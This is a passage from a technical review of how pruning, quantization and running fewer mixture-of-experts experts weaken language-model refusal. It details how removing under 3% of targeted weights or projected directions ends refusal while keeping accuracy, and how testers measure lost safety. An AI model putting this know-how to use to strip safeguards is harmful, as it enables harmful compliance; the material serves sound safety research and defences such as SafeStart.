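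Refusal relies partly on ordinary language ability, so a component that helps the model understand any request will score highly on harmful requests too. Removing that component damages the model's general abilities as well as refusal. The search therefore has to compare each component's score on harmful requests with its score on ordinary ones.

### Subtracting the useful weights

Wei and colleagues searched the Llama-2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion weights, which Meta had trained extensively for safety. They used 420 instructions from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful instructions, to find components and kept 100 for testing. Their safety data paired the 420 instructions with the model's own refusals. Their utility data contained general instructions and answers, none related to safety.

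They then gave each weight a SNIP score on each dataset and took a set difference:

S(p, q) = Sˢ(q) − Sᵘ(p)

Here Sˢ(q) is the top q% of weights by safety score and Sᵘ(p) is the top p% by utility score. The minus sign drops every weight that is on both lists. Like Wanda, the method ranks weights only against others that feed the same neuron. (Wei and colleagues call single weights "neurons", so their 3% of neurons means 3% of weights.)

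The two-weight example from the discussion of calibration text shows the effect. Weight A scored 0.9 on both ordinary text and harmful requests, and weight B scored 0.15 on ordinary text and 1.8 on harmful requests. The top half of the safety list is B and the top half of the utility list is A, so subtracting the utility set from the safety set leaves B.

Removing less than 3% of the weights this way raised the harmful compliance rate from 0% to over 90%. Average accuracy on seven question-answering and reasoning tasks fell from 58% but stayed above 50%. When the test also included attempts to defeat refusal, removing less than 1% was enough. Without the subtraction, removing the weights with the highest safety scores also ended refusal, but accuracy fell to about 35%.

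The 90% figure may somewhat overstate the rate of harmful help, because Wei and colleagues counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as compliance, which would include nonsense. The accuracy scores make it unlikely that the replies were mostly nonsense, but a model can choose correct answers on a test and still write poorly.

They also tried a common alternative, probing, which looks for components that carry information about harm. For each of the 7-billion-weight model's 1,024 attention heads, they trained a simple classifier to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. More than half of the classifiers were over 95% accurate. But for the same loss in the model's accuracy, pruning the heads with the best classifiers weakened refusal less than pruning by set difference did. Many heads carry information about harm that refusal doesn't depend on. *Tripwire* (2026) makes a similar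 criticism of methods that pick safety neurons with a classifier, and adds that the methods don't control how many neurons they pick by mistake.

### Directions in a weight matrix

Refusal may also depend on a pattern spread over many weights, each of which looks unimportant on its own. To find such patterns, Wei and colleagues recorded a layer's inputs X while the model wrote its replies, and multiplied them by the weight matrix W to get the outputs WX. A singular value decomposition of WX ranks directions by how much of the output lies along them. If the columns of U are the top directions, multiplying an output by Π = UUᵀ keeps the part that lies along them and removes the rest.

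Refusals give one such matrix, Πˢ, and general replies give another, Πᵘ. The safety-critical part of the layer is then

ΔW = (I − Πᵘ) Πˢ W

Πˢ keeps the part of the layer's output along the refusal directions, and I − Πᵘ removes whatever general replies also use. Suppose a layer has two outputs, with refusals along the direction (0.6, 0.8) and general replies along (1, 0). Removing everything along (0.6, 0.8) would change both outputs. I − Πᵘ leaves only the (0, 0.8) part, so subtracting ΔW from W changes only the second output.

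Removing fewer than 100 of the 4,096 directions broke refusal while preserving accuracy. Without the projection, removing just the top safety direction cut accuracy from 58% to 38%.

Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, doubt that any such directions affect only safety. In five Llama and Qwen models, they found the main directions in which alignment or safety training had changed the weights. They then trained the models further, on either mathematics or harmful answers, and kept only the part of the new change that lay along those directions. Models that kept this part were better at mathematics after the mathematics training, and gave more harmful replies after the harmful training, than models that kept an equally large random part. Removing these directions after training on a mixture of the two reduced both harmfulness and mathematical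 ability.

This doesn't contradict Wei and colleagues, because Ponkshe and colleagues did not first remove the directions that general ability depends on. But it suggests that a defence based on the main directions of safety training would protect or block learning in general.

### Removing the least relevant weights

Wei and colleagues also removed the weights with the lowest safety scores. This made the model slightly harder to attack and kept its accuracy above 50%. Removing 10% of the weights at random brought accuracy below 50% and made the model less safe. Removing the least relevant directions helped against one kind of attack and had mixed results against another.

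Some of these weights seem to work against safety. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) develops this idea into a method that removes weights associated with unsafe behaviour. Pruning doesn't reliably improve safety, though. When Chhabra and Khalili removed weights with low scores on refusals from a Llama 2 chat model, the model became slightly easier to attack.

### Freezing the critical weights

Further training, even on harmless data, can undo a model's refusals. If refusal depends on a few weights, freezing them during training might prevent this. Wei and colleagues froze the weights with the highest safety scores and trained the 7-billion-weight model on 10, 50 or 100 examples from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions. The table shows the harmful compliance rate afterwards.

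| Share of weights frozen | 10 examples | 50 examples | 100 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 91% | 94% |
| 9.6% | 52% | 92% | 94% |
| 28.8% | 38% | 91% | 94% |
| 48.1% | 34% | 91% | 94% |
| 67.3% | 23% | 85% | 89% |

Freezing weights helped when the model was trained on 10 examples, but only if it covered a large part of the model. With 50 or 100 examples, it made almost no difference until two-thirds of the weights were frozen, and only a small difference even then. Wei and colleagues think training may create new pathways around the old safety mechanism. Keeping the original weights intact would not prevent that.

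### Adding safety by copying activations

Removal tests show which components a model needs in order to refuse. In *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024) instead asked which neurons are enough to make a less safe model behave safely.

They trained Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B to follow instructions, then trained them further for safety. The training only rescaled the outputs of neurons, so each neuron kept its meaning and the two versions were comparable. Each neuron's importance was how much its activation (its output) differed between the versions while they processed the same replies:

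change score = √(average of (a₁ − a₂)²)

Here a₁ and a₂ are the neuron's activations in the two versions, and the average runs over all tokens of the replies.

To test the top neurons, Chen and colleagues ran both versions side by side. At each token of the reply, they copied these neurons' activations from the safer version into the other one, which then generated the next token. Copying about 20,000 neurons, between 2.9% and 5.7% of the total, restored over 90% of the safety performance. Copying the same number of random neurons from each layer had no effect.

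A separate model scored the replies, giving safer ones lower scores. On BeaverTails, a set of harmful requests, copying lowered Llama 2's score from −2.4 to −12.0, slightly below the safety-trained version's −11.8. But the 90% figure seems to compare final scores, which overstates the effect in models that were already fairly safe. Gemma's score fell from −8.2 to −12.6, which is 93% of the safety-trained version's −13.6 but closes only 81% of the gap between the two versions. On HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, copying closed between 71% and 82% of the gap in the three models. The neurons clearly affect safety beyond the data used to identify them, but they don't account for all of the improvement.

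Chen and colleagues repeated the search with models trained for helpfulness and found that about 15,000 neurons were important for both helpfulness and safety. Copying these neurons' activations from a helpful model into a safe one made it more helpful and less safe, while copying them from the safe model into the helpful one made that model safer and less helpful. Safety therefore depends on how active the neurons are as well as on whether they are present. Pruning that keeps all of them could still cause a model to lose refusals by changing the inputs they receive.

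### The Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis

Li and Kim (2024), in *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis*, offer a reason why a few components might be enough to produce safe behaviour. They argue that a model that can already carry out harmful requests has the knowledge and reasoning it needs, so safety training only has to teach it to choose between fulfilling and refusing a request, along with a few standard ways to refuse. If the task is that simple, a small part of the network could handle it.

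Li and Kim's first evidence comes from the internal states of three Llama models. They compared the state for a harmful request alone with the states for the same request followed by the start of a refusal or the start of a harmful answer. At every depth in the network, the state for the request alone was closer to the refusal state in safety-trained models, and closer to the harmful-answer state in models trained only to follow instructions. Li and Kim call this evidence necessary but not sufficient. It also reveals little about how many components are involved, because any model about to refuse might show the same pattern.

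The pruning evidence is more direct. Li and Kim scored whole neurons and channels on safety data and on utility data, sorted them into groups by the two scores, and tested the effect of removing each group from Llama-2-7B-chat.

| Units removed | Harmful compliance with system prompt | Harmful compliance without it | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 18% | 58.3% |
| "Exclusive safety" units (1.3%) | 19% | 84% | 56.9% |
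| "Exclusive utility" units (13.3%) | 23% | 48% | 42.7% |
| Redundant units (14.8%) | 6% | 19% | 55.5% |

In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing the 1.4% of units classed as exclusive to safety raised compliance from 2% to 80% with the system prompt and from 29% to 93% without it. Accuracy fell by 3.6 points.

The units are less separate than their labels imply. Removing "exclusive utility" units from Llama 2 also made it comply more often, and about 70% of its units served both safety and utility. Li and Kim therefore say that safety relies on a small set of units but is not built from them alone. The ICLR 2026 version of *Superficial Safety Alignment Hypothesis* replaces "exclusive safety units" with "safety critical units", which fits the evidence better.

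Li and Kim had more success with freezing than Wei and colleagues. They froze the safety units and the most important 6% of the shared ones, then trained Llama 2 on Alpaca. The share of replies that GPT-4 rated highly harmful rose from 0.3% to 7.2%, compared with 16.1% when nothing was frozen. When they froze all the shared units too, it rose to 4.5%. They trained the frozen models twice as long so that they learned the new task as well as the unfrozen model did.

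The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the training did very different amounts of damage. With nothing frozen, Li and Kim's model answered 5.3% of AdvBench requests after training on Alpaca, judged by whether its replies contained refusal phrases. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the figure was 94% after training on 100 examples. Freezing seems to reduce mild damage but do little against severe damage.

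### Whether different data lead to the same components

Wei and colleagues, Chen and colleagues, and Li and Kim each used harmful requests from one main source to locate the components that safe behaviour depends on. If safety depends on a fixed set of components, requests from another source should identify the same ones. Li, Su and colleagues (2026) tested this with ten datasets and four methods in *Can LLM Safety Be Ensured by Constraining Parameter Regions?*

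They measured agreement by intersection over union (IoU), the number of components that every search found divided by the number that at least one search found:

IoU = |S₁ ∩ S₂ ∩ … ∩ Sₙ| / |S₁ ∪ S₂ ∪ … ∪ Sₙ|

An IoU of 1 means all the sets are identical, and 0 means no component is in all of them. Suppose three searches find the weights {1, 2, 3, 4}, {1, 2, 3, 5} and {1, 2, 4, 5}. Any two sets share three weights out of five, an IoU of 0.6. All three share only weights 1 and 2, so their joint IoU is 2/5, or 0.4. If weight 1 is removed from every set because it also matters for general ability, the joint IoU falls to 1/4, or 0.25.

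| Method | Components | IoU over ten datasets | IoU after removing utility components |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNIP | single weights | 0.28–0.46 | 0.15–0.26 |
| Wanda | single weights | 0.55–0.72 | 0.25–0.37 |
| SafeNeuron | neurons | 0.48–0.62 | 0.14–0.19 |
| NLSR | weights in small matrices added for safety training | 0.01–0.45 | 0.001–0.09 |

The fourth method, SafeLayer, looks for a run of consecutive layers. Li and colleagues could not reproduce its final step, so they have no overlap figures for it.

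They describe the overlap as low to moderate, which is fair if the ideal is 1. But an IoU over ten sets is a strict measure, as the example shows, and random selection would produce almost no overlap. Two random selections of 1% of a model's weights have an IoU of about 0.005. However, some of the agreement has nothing to do with safety, because the weight sizes in Wanda's score are the same whatever the data. That probably helps explain why Wanda's lists agree more than SNIP's and lose so much of their agreement when the utility components are removed.

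The parts a search finds also depend on the kind of request. Li and colleagues added the ten datasets one by one for SafeNeuron on Llama 3. The first nine were samples from one source, and the ninth reduced the IoU by only 3.3%. The tenth came from a different source and reduced it by 23.7%. They also ran separate searches for single types of harm, such as cybercrime or drugs. With SNIP and Wanda, types with more similar requests gave more similar lists (correlations of 0.51 to 0.77). With SafeNeuron, this link was weak.

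Li and colleagues measured where the lists agreed but did not measure the effect of removing the components on each list. They present their results as a test of consistency and do not deny that the methods have worked in particular settings.

### Pruning a vision-language model

In *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models*, Elluru, Singh and colleagues (2026) tested whether supposedly critical components are needed at all in models that answer questions about images. In these models, an image encoder turns the picture into a set of vectors, and a projector or similar module converts them into a form that the language model can use.

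They first examined how compression affects the insides of two smaller models, BLIP-VQA and LLaVA-1.5-7B, compressing only the parts that handle images. In LLaVA, the set of the 25 most important components stayed much the same after Wanda removed half the weights (intersection over union, or IoU, of 0.76) and after 4-bit quantization (0.80). The set of the 25 least important components changed far more under quantization (0.12) than under pruning (0.44).

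After pruning, 92% of LLaVA's features, or patterns of activation, still had a counterpart in the original model, but the average cosine similarity between counterparts was 0.47, where 1 means the same direction. After quantization, fewer features had a counterpart (76%), but the counterparts were more similar (0.73). So a pruned model can rely on the same components as before even though the information in them has changed.

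To study safety, Elluru and colleagues used the larger LLaVA-1.6-13B and built VLMSafe-420, a benchmark of 420 harmful inputs, each with a harmless counterpart. The harm is in the text in 226 cases, in the image in 150, and in writing inside the image in 44. Another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, classified each reply as a genuine refusal, an incoherent failure or a harmful answer.

| Version | Genuine refusal | Incoherent | Harmful compliance |
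|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 39.0% | 0.0% | 61.0% |
| 10% of weights removed | 37.0% | 1.4% | 61.6% |
| 20% removed | 35.6% | 2.1% | 62.3% |
| 30% removed | 31.7% | 3.8% | 64.4% |
| 50% removed | 22.0% | 22.0% | 56.1% |
| 4-bit quantization | 33.9% | 1.9% | 64.2% |

Elluru and colleagues report a sharp change between 30% and 50% sparsity. It is clearest in the incoherent replies, which rose from 3.8% to 22.0%. Genuine refusals fell by 7.3 points between the unpruned model and 30% sparsity, and by another 9.7 points between 30% and 50%. Without a measurement at 40%, the exact point of the change is unknown. The harmful compliance rate alone would have been misleading. It was lower at 50% sparsity than in the unpruned model because the pruned model was less able to answer, even though it also refused less often.

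They then used activation patching to look for the components behind refusal. This method swaps a component's activations between a harmless input and a harmful one and measures how far the model moves towards or away from refusing. The projector scored highest, followed by attention blocks in layers 13 to 16 and feed-forward blocks in layers 17 and 19. Pruning the top 30 components to 50% sparsity left a genuine refusal rate of 32.5%, compared with an average of 32.6% over ten trials of pruning 30 random components. Pruning only the projector left 35.8%, despite its top score.

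This is good evidence that a high patching score doesn't mean a component is indispensable, but it is a weak test of whether refusal depends on a small set of weights. The components were 81 whole attention and feed-forward blocks, and each pruned block lost only half its weights. A random 30 of the 81 includes about 11 of the top 30 on average, so the two groups overlapped substantially. The model also complied with 61% of harmful requests before any pruning, so it had less refusal to lose than Llama 2.

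Pruning the other 51 components did more harm: 27.7% of replies were genuine refusals and 12.6% were incoherent. Elluru and colleagues conclude that refusal in this model follows a pathway spread over the middle layers, and that this pathway tolerates selective damage but not heavy pruning everywhere.

### Enough to break refusal, but not the only set

Refusal may depend on several small sets of weights, so that removing any one of them ends it, just as breaking any one link breaks a chain. Two such sets could have an IoU of zero. Wei and colleagues could therefore find one set even though another dataset would have led them to a different one. The low overlap that Li and colleagues found rules out a single fixed list, at least with current methods, but it doesn't rule out small sets whose removal breaks refusal.

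In *SafeEvo*, Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide direct evidence that such sets are not unique. They put a switch on each feed-forward neuron and trained the switches to select a small set of neurons that could produce refusals on its own, and without which the model would comply with harmful requests. They worked mostly with models that had no safety training, which still refuse some harmful requests. In Llama-3-8B, removing the selected neurons, under 1% of the total, raised compliance on HarmBench from 48% to 91%. Removing the same number of random neurons had a much smaller effect.

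When Yu and colleagues repeated the search on the same model, they got different sets that also reproduced refusal, with an average overlap of only 0.26. If two sets are the same size, that overlap means each shares about 41% of its neurons with the other. Removing one set therefore removes a large part of the other, which may be why the model has no working backup.

The selected neurons on their own produced refusals to 100% of harmful requests. This result needs some caution, because a set of neurons that produced refusals to every request, harmful or not, would get the same score.

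Findings are more consistent at a coarser scale. Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Localizing Safety Alignment*, copied weights from safety-trained models into matching models without that training. In a Qwen-based pair, they tested 100 harmful requests that only the safety-trained model refused. Copying all the feed-forward weights made the other model refuse 61 of them, while copying all the attention weights made it refuse 8. This agrees with Wei and colleagues, who found less overlap between safety and utility in feed-forward layers. But copying the feed-forward weights also made the model refuse 33 of 100 harmless requests.

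Among blocks of four layers, layers 8 to 11 had the largest effect, with 13 refusals. Zong and colleagues then added blocks one at a time, choosing the one that helped most at each step. Layers 8 to 11 came first for both pairs of models on all three sets of harmful requests, although in the Llama pair they never produced more than 2 refusals out of 30 on their own. The order of the remaining blocks depended on the requests. In the larger test, six blocks gave 64 refusals and adding the seventh reduced this to 61. A component's importance therefore depends partly on which others are present, which a ranking that scores each component separately can't capture.

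The easiest way to protect a model during pruning is to search with several kinds of harmful requests and keep every component that any search finds. This can mean keeping only a small share of the weights. Li and colleagues listed the top 1% of weights by SNIP score in Llama-2-7B-chat for each of ten datasets. The weights on all ten lists made up 29% of the weights on at least one list (an IoU of 0.29). The shared weights can't exceed 1% of the model, so the combined lists cover at most 1%/0.29, or about 3.4%. Types of harm missing from the ten datasets could add more.

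Such a list also goes out of date with further training, so the search needs to be repeated. Yu and colleagues followed Llama-3-8B through safety training and found that the overlap between its original refusal neurons and the later ones fell to about 0.60. *NeuronGuard* (2026) proposes another option, which is to train the model to spread refusal over more neurons so that it depends less on any small set.

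## Testing a pruned model for lost safety

No list of safety-critical components is complete, so developers still have to check whether a pruned model refuses harmful requests. They usually measure its perplexity and its scores on multiple-choice knowledge tests, but both can stay almost unchanged while the model becomes less likely to refuse.

### What the test needs

A good test gives the original model and the pruned one the same prompts with the same settings. The test needs the original as a baseline because few models refuse every harmful request even before pruning. In one test, the unpruned Moonlight-16B, an open-weight mixture-of-experts model, answered 37% of plain harmful requests.

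The prompts should include:

- plain harmful requests
- the same requests with added text that discourages refusal, because a weakened model may still refuse the plain version
- harmless requests that sound harmful, to measure over-refusal (XSTest, a common set, has 250 of these)
- questions that test general ability

Testers also have to check that the replies make sense. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues ran Qwen3-30B-A3B with 2 experts per token instead of 8, and harmful compliance on plain requests seemed to rise from 1.3% to 31.6%. But 67 of the 147 replies behind the increase were mostly repetition, and the model's score on the GSM8K maths test had fallen from 92.7% to 3.1%. With a different labelling method, the increase was only 1.5 percentage points.

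*Imprint Reader* (2026) sorts replies to harmful requests into refusals, non-refusals and garbled text, much as Elluru and colleagues did for their vision-language model. It sorts replies to harmless requests into normal answers, over-refusals and garbled text.

A fluent reply can also be neither a refusal nor a harmful answer. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) gives examples from models pruned of weights involved in harmful responses. One model, asked for a poem praising a genocide, condemned the genocide instead. Others recommended a published novel instead of writing what the user wanted, or stopped before giving any usable detail. On a standard automatic measure, these replies often scored only a little lower than the unpruned model's harmful ones.

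### Judge models and human labels

A test like this produces thousands of replies, so researchers usually have another language model, called a judge model, label each one. The simplest alternative is to search the replies for standard refusal phrases. Either way, people should label a sample by hand to find out how often the automatic labels are wrong.

For *What Breaks and What Comes Back*, one author labelled 240 replies without knowing which model had written them. The phrase search agreed with 92% of these labels and missed some refusals. Von Rad and colleagues checked two judges against human labels on 200 examples and found 97% agreement for GPT-4o and 91% for a smaller classifier.

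High agreement on a mixed sample can hide a bias that matters for one model. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues used two automated judges, Meta's Llama Guard 3 and a classifier published with HarmBench, and had two people label 587 replies as harmful or not. The two people agreed 97.3% of the time. On Qwen1.5-MoE's replies to prompts discouraging refusal, Llama Guard caught 98.8% of the replies that one of these people labelled harmful, but it also flagged about a third of the others. The HarmBench classifier caught only 83.1% and flagged about a quarter of the others.

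Most of Llama Guard's false alarms were partial answers, in which the model went along with the request but wrote something vague or unusable. If removing components makes partial answers more common, Llama Guard will overstate the increase in harmful answers.

### Running fewer experts

Operators can speed up a mixture-of-experts model without deleting anything by having the router select fewer experts for each token. In common serving software, this is a one-line settings change. An earlier study of twelve models recommended keeping about two thirds of the experts normally selected, which preserved 98.8% of accuracy on average. Unlike pruning, this keeps all the weights in memory, but the computation for each token still loses some of its components.

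Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested how the recommended setting affects refusal, using 472 harmful requests from two public sets, HarmBench and StrongREJECT. Each model received every request on its own, inside a prompt that discourages refusal, and inside a prompt that dictates the answer's opening words. The models always chose the most probable next token, so random sampling did not affect the comparison.

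The table shows the harmful compliance rate before and after the change for the seven models in the main test, as labelled by Llama Guard.

| Model | Experts kept | Plain request | Prompt discouraging refusal | Prompt dictating the opening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-MoE | 3 of 4 | 7.6% → 7.6% | 46.6% → 65.0% | 79.9% → 86.7% |
| OLMoE | 6 of 8 | 3.4% → 2.8% | 24.2% → 33.7% | 30.9% → 36.2% |
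| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4 of 6 | 12.3% → 15.7% | 43.6% → 50.2% | 45.3% → 43.0% |
| Ling-lite-1.5 | 4 of 6 | 8.7% → 9.5% | 41.7% → 42.6% | 58.5% → 65.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 3 of 4 | 1.7% → 1.1% | 6.6% → 5.9% | 0.2% → 0.2% |
| Qwen3-30B | 6 of 8 | 1.3% → 1.3% | 10.0% → 5.7% | 5.5% → 1.9% |
| Moonlight-16B | 4 of 6 | 37.3% → 32.4% | 86.9% → 81.6% | 91.7% → 91.1% |

When the prompt discouraged refusal, harmful compliance rose most in Qwen1.5-MoE (18.4 points), followed by OLMoE (9.5) and DeepSeek-V2-Lite (6.6). Qwen3 and Moonlight became safer, and Ling-lite and GPT-OSS did not change significantly. Two models added later got worse only when they lost more experts.

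Ordinary tests would have missed the problem. MMLU scores fell by at most 1.8 points on any model with accuracy results, and GSM8K scores by at most 3.5. Even the unsafe prompts in XSTest, which contain no text discouraging refusal, showed little sign of it. Qwen1.5-MoE refused 97.0% of them before the change and 95.5% after it.

The human labels support the result for Qwen1.5-MoE but reduce its size. Compliance rose by 13.6 points when only clearly harmful answers were counted. The other 4.8 points in Llama Guard's figure came from extra false alarms, mostly on partial answers. For DeepSeek-V2-Lite, the human labels gave a rise of only 2.5 points, which could be chance, or 4.7 points when partial answers were included.

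Some models rescale the gate values of the selected experts so that their total stays the same however many experts run. In models that don't, dropping an expert also shrinks the combined output. All five models without rescaling became significantly more compliant at some reduction in the number of experts. Of the four with rescaling, only Qwen3 did so under the prompt discouraging refusal, and only with 2 of its 8 experts, when it could barely do arithmetic.

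The smaller output explains part of the damage. Shrinking it without dropping any experts raised compliance by 4 to 8 points on the three affected models. Dropping experts while keeping the output at its usual size produced a clear rise only on Qwen1.5-MoE, of 12.3 points.

The method of choosing experts also mattered. One alternative, which keeps experts until their combined gate value reaches a threshold, raised compliance on Qwen1.5-MoE by 30.1 points. Another, which drops experts whose gate values are small compared with the largest one, caused no significant increase on any of the three models at a similar average number of experts.

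### Comparing the models prompt by prompt

Because both versions of a model answer the same prompts, the test can count how many answers changed in each direction. On Qwen1.5-MoE, 46.6% of 472 is 220 harmful answers and 65.0% is 307. The 472 pairs of answers divide as follows:

| | Harmful with fewer experts | Not harmful with fewer experts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful with all experts | 206 | 14 | 220 |
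| Not harmful with all experts | 101 | 151 | 252 |
| Total | 307 | 165 | 472 |

A forward flip is a prompt whose answer becomes harmful, and a reverse flip is one whose answer stops being harmful. Here there were 101 forward flips and 14 reverse flips, a net increase of 87 harmful answers (18.4% of 472).

The McNemar test asks whether such an imbalance could be chance. It ignores the 357 prompts whose label stayed the same, since they say nothing about the direction of the change. If running fewer experts had no systematic effect, each of the 115 flips would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The probability of a split at least as uneven as 101 to 14 is then

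p = 2 × [C(115, 0) + C(115, 1) + … + C(115, 14)] / 2¹¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹⁷

where C(115, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the 115 flips go in the rarer direction. The factor of 2 covers an equally uneven split the other way. On DeepSeek-V2-Lite, with 63 forward flips and 32 reverse flips, p is about 0.002.

Some answers flip even when nobody changes the model. Graphics chips add numbers in different orders depending on which requests they process together, and the resulting rounding differences can change a word and then the rest of the answer. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues measured this by rerunning the original models with the prompts in a different order. In one rerun of Qwen1.5-MoE, 9 answers flipped from safe to harmful (forward flips) and 11 from harmful to safe (reverse flips), so the number of harmful answers fell from 220 to 218.

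Across 84 such comparisons, the largest net change was 2.75 points. Four had p-values below 0.05, about as many as chance alone would produce. With a few hundred prompts, a change of two or three points is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. A single run of the original model can also be a poor baseline. All four reruns of one later model, DeepSeek-MoE-16B, were 1.5 to 3.6 points below its first run.

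A model's behaviour can change even when its harmful compliance rate doesn't. On plain requests, Qwen1.5-MoE had the same rate with fewer experts, but 14 answers had become harmful and 14 others had stopped being harmful. Rerunning the original model changed only 9 labels, compared with these 28.

### What zero failures can rule out

A pruned model that refuses every harmful request in a test may still answer some in use. If its true harmful compliance rate is r, the probability of seeing no failures in n independent prompts is

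(1 − r)ⁿ

A model that would answer 3% of harmful requests has a 0.97¹⁰⁰, or about 4.8%, chance of passing a 100-prompt test without a failure. After zero failures in n prompts, the usual 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, which is 3% for 100 prompts, 0.6% for 472, and 0.1% for about 3,000.

This calculation also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the harmful requests the model will get. Public benchmarks are not random samples, and people trying to defeat refusal will keep looking for requests that work. Adding more prompts of the same kind lowers the limit only for that kind of prompt. Qwen1.5-MoE would have passed a test made up of plain requests, with its rate unchanged, however many requests the test included.

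### Why the first tokens matter

Each new token depends on the ones before it, so a reply that opens as a refusal tends to continue as one. Safety training mostly changes the first few tokens of a reply. Small changes to how the model computes those tokens can therefore have a large effect on the whole reply.

On Qwen1.5-MoE, 92 of the 101 replies that became harmful differed from the original reply at the first token. This is only suggestive, because a refusal and a harmful answer will often diverge early anyway. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tested the idea more directly by changing the number of experts partway through a reply.

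Running fewer experts for only the prompt and the first token still produced 91% of the increase in compliance on Qwen1.5-MoE and 62% on OLMoE. Running fewer experts only after the first token raised compliance by at most 0.9 points on any of the three affected models.

They traced much of the effect to the refusal direction, a pattern in a model's activations that earlier researchers had found to control refusal. With fewer experts, the activations at the end of the prompt shifted along this direction towards those typical of harmless requests. Undoing the shift removed 97% of the first-token effect on Qwen1.5-MoE and 71% on OLMoE, while shifts along random directions did not help. Adding the shift to the original model reproduced most or all of the effect.

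This doesn't hold for every model. DeepSeek-MoE-16B became more compliant when it had only half its experts, but the first token did not account for the increase.

### Running all experts at the start

Based on these results, Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues proposed SafeStart, a remedy that adds little computation. It runs all the selected experts for the prompt and the first eight tokens of the reply, then switches to the smaller number of experts. They tested it on the original requests and on 889 others that they had not used to design it. The table gives the change in harmful compliance, in percentage points, when the prompt discouraged refusal.

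| | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | OLMoE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer experts throughout, 472 requests | +18.4 | +6.6 | +9.5 |
| SafeStart, 472 requests | −0.6 | +0.6 | +1.3 |
| Fewer experts throughout, 889 new requests | +21.4 | +5.8 | +10.3 |
| SafeStart, 889 new requests | +0.6 | +2.6 | +0.8 |

The researchers decided before running the new requests that SafeStart would pass if they could rule out an increase of 3 points or more. It passed on Qwen1.5-MoE and OLMoE but not on DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where it removed only 56% of the increase.

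Most replies are much longer than eight tokens, so SafeStart gives up little speed. Running fewer experts throughout made text generation 15 to 28% faster when the computer handled eight requests at once, and SafeStart kept at least 85% of that gain. With 128 requests at once, almost every expert is in use for some request, so running fewer per token saved at most 5% on four of the six models timed. In those cases, an operator would be weakening refusal for very little extra speed.

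SafeStart is weaker against prompts that delay the choice between answering and refusing. With SafeStart, Ling-lite's compliance rose by 12.5 points when the prompt dictated the opening words, compared with 6.8 points when the model used fewer experts throughout. Extending the protection to 32 tokens reduced the increase to 1.5 points but slowed the model somewhat.

The remedy also requires the experts to still be in memory, because deleted experts can't be switched back on. Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues tried removing a quarter of the experts with REAP, but GSM8K scores fell by 30 points for Qwen1.5-MoE and 52 points for OLMoE. They suspected a problem with their setup and left those models out of the comparison, so their results don't show how permanent removal affects refusal.

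### Compressed experts and misleading benchmark gains

Szentmiklossy, Lasby and colleagues (2026), in *Unmasking the Hidden Fairness, Bias, and Safety Costs of Compression*, studied permanent compression of experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B and ERNIE-4.5-21B-A3B. They varied the compression method and the proportion of safety data. The effect of compressing experts depended heavily on the safety data. *HC-SMoE* (2025), which groups similar experts and merges each group into one without retraining, was the least stable method overall. Quantization was generally more stable but still changed the models' behaviour, and setting individual weights to zero could change it substantially.

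Some benchmark gains were misleading. A few heavily pruned models looked steadier on certain fairness tests, but Szentmiklossy and colleagues found that these models' replies to the same prompts had drifted further from the original model's. A model that has lost some ability to tell groups of people apart could well score better on a fairness test, which is another reason to read the replies alongside the score.

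### Safety and general ability after compression

Von Rad and colleagues tested whether compressed models that keep more of their general ability also keep more of their safety. They compared pruning, quantization and distillation, mainly on LLaMA-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B. Their safety score combines how well a model resists adversarial prompts, refuses to assist misuse and avoids over-refusal. The table gives each score as a percentage of the original model's.

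| Method | LLaMA: knowledge | LLaMA: safety | Qwen: knowledge | Qwen: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights | 83.7 | 100.7 | 90.4 | 76.7 |
| Wanda, two in every four weights | 61.1 | 95.7 | 82.8 | 89.3 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit quantization | 99.9 | 84.4 | 99.1 | 86.8 |
| AWQ, 4-bit quantization | 99.8 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 93.1 |
| Pruning followed by distillation | 92.3 | 86.4 | 91.9 | 71.9 |

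(The last row uses different methods for the two models: removal of layers for LLaMA and a gentler form of pruning called Low-Rank Clone for Qwen.)

Across all 17 combinations of model and method, the rank correlation between general performance and safety was −0.04. Three other measures, including truthfulness, followed performance closely, with correlations between 0.73 and 0.90. Seventeen cases are too few to rule out a modest link between performance and safety, but relying on such a link is dangerous. With GPTQ, LLaMA kept nearly all of its knowledge but lost about 16% of its safety score.

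The near-perfect safety scores for pruned LLaMA models also need some caution. A model that refuses less often may do better on harmless requests and worse on harmful ones, and a combined score would hide both changes. *What Breaks and What Comes Back* counted refusals of unsafe prompts separately and found that depth pruning lowered the refusal rate from 66–97% to 29–51%.

### Bias after pruning

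Pruning can also make a model rely more on stereotypes. Rath and Maliakkal (2026) tested this in *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* using BBQ, a set of questions about people from different social groups. They chose the 12,148 questions in five categories where the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". One of the two wrong choices fits a stereotype, and a model guessing at random would choose it a third of the time.

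They pruned three models with 4 to 9 billion weights by several methods. The most striking case was Mistral-7B after Wanda removed half its weights. Perplexity rose by only 3.5%, from 4.37 to 4.52, but the share of stereotyped answers rose by about 84%, from 28.2% to 51.9%. Random guessing would give a share of about a third, so the pruned model was not just guessing.

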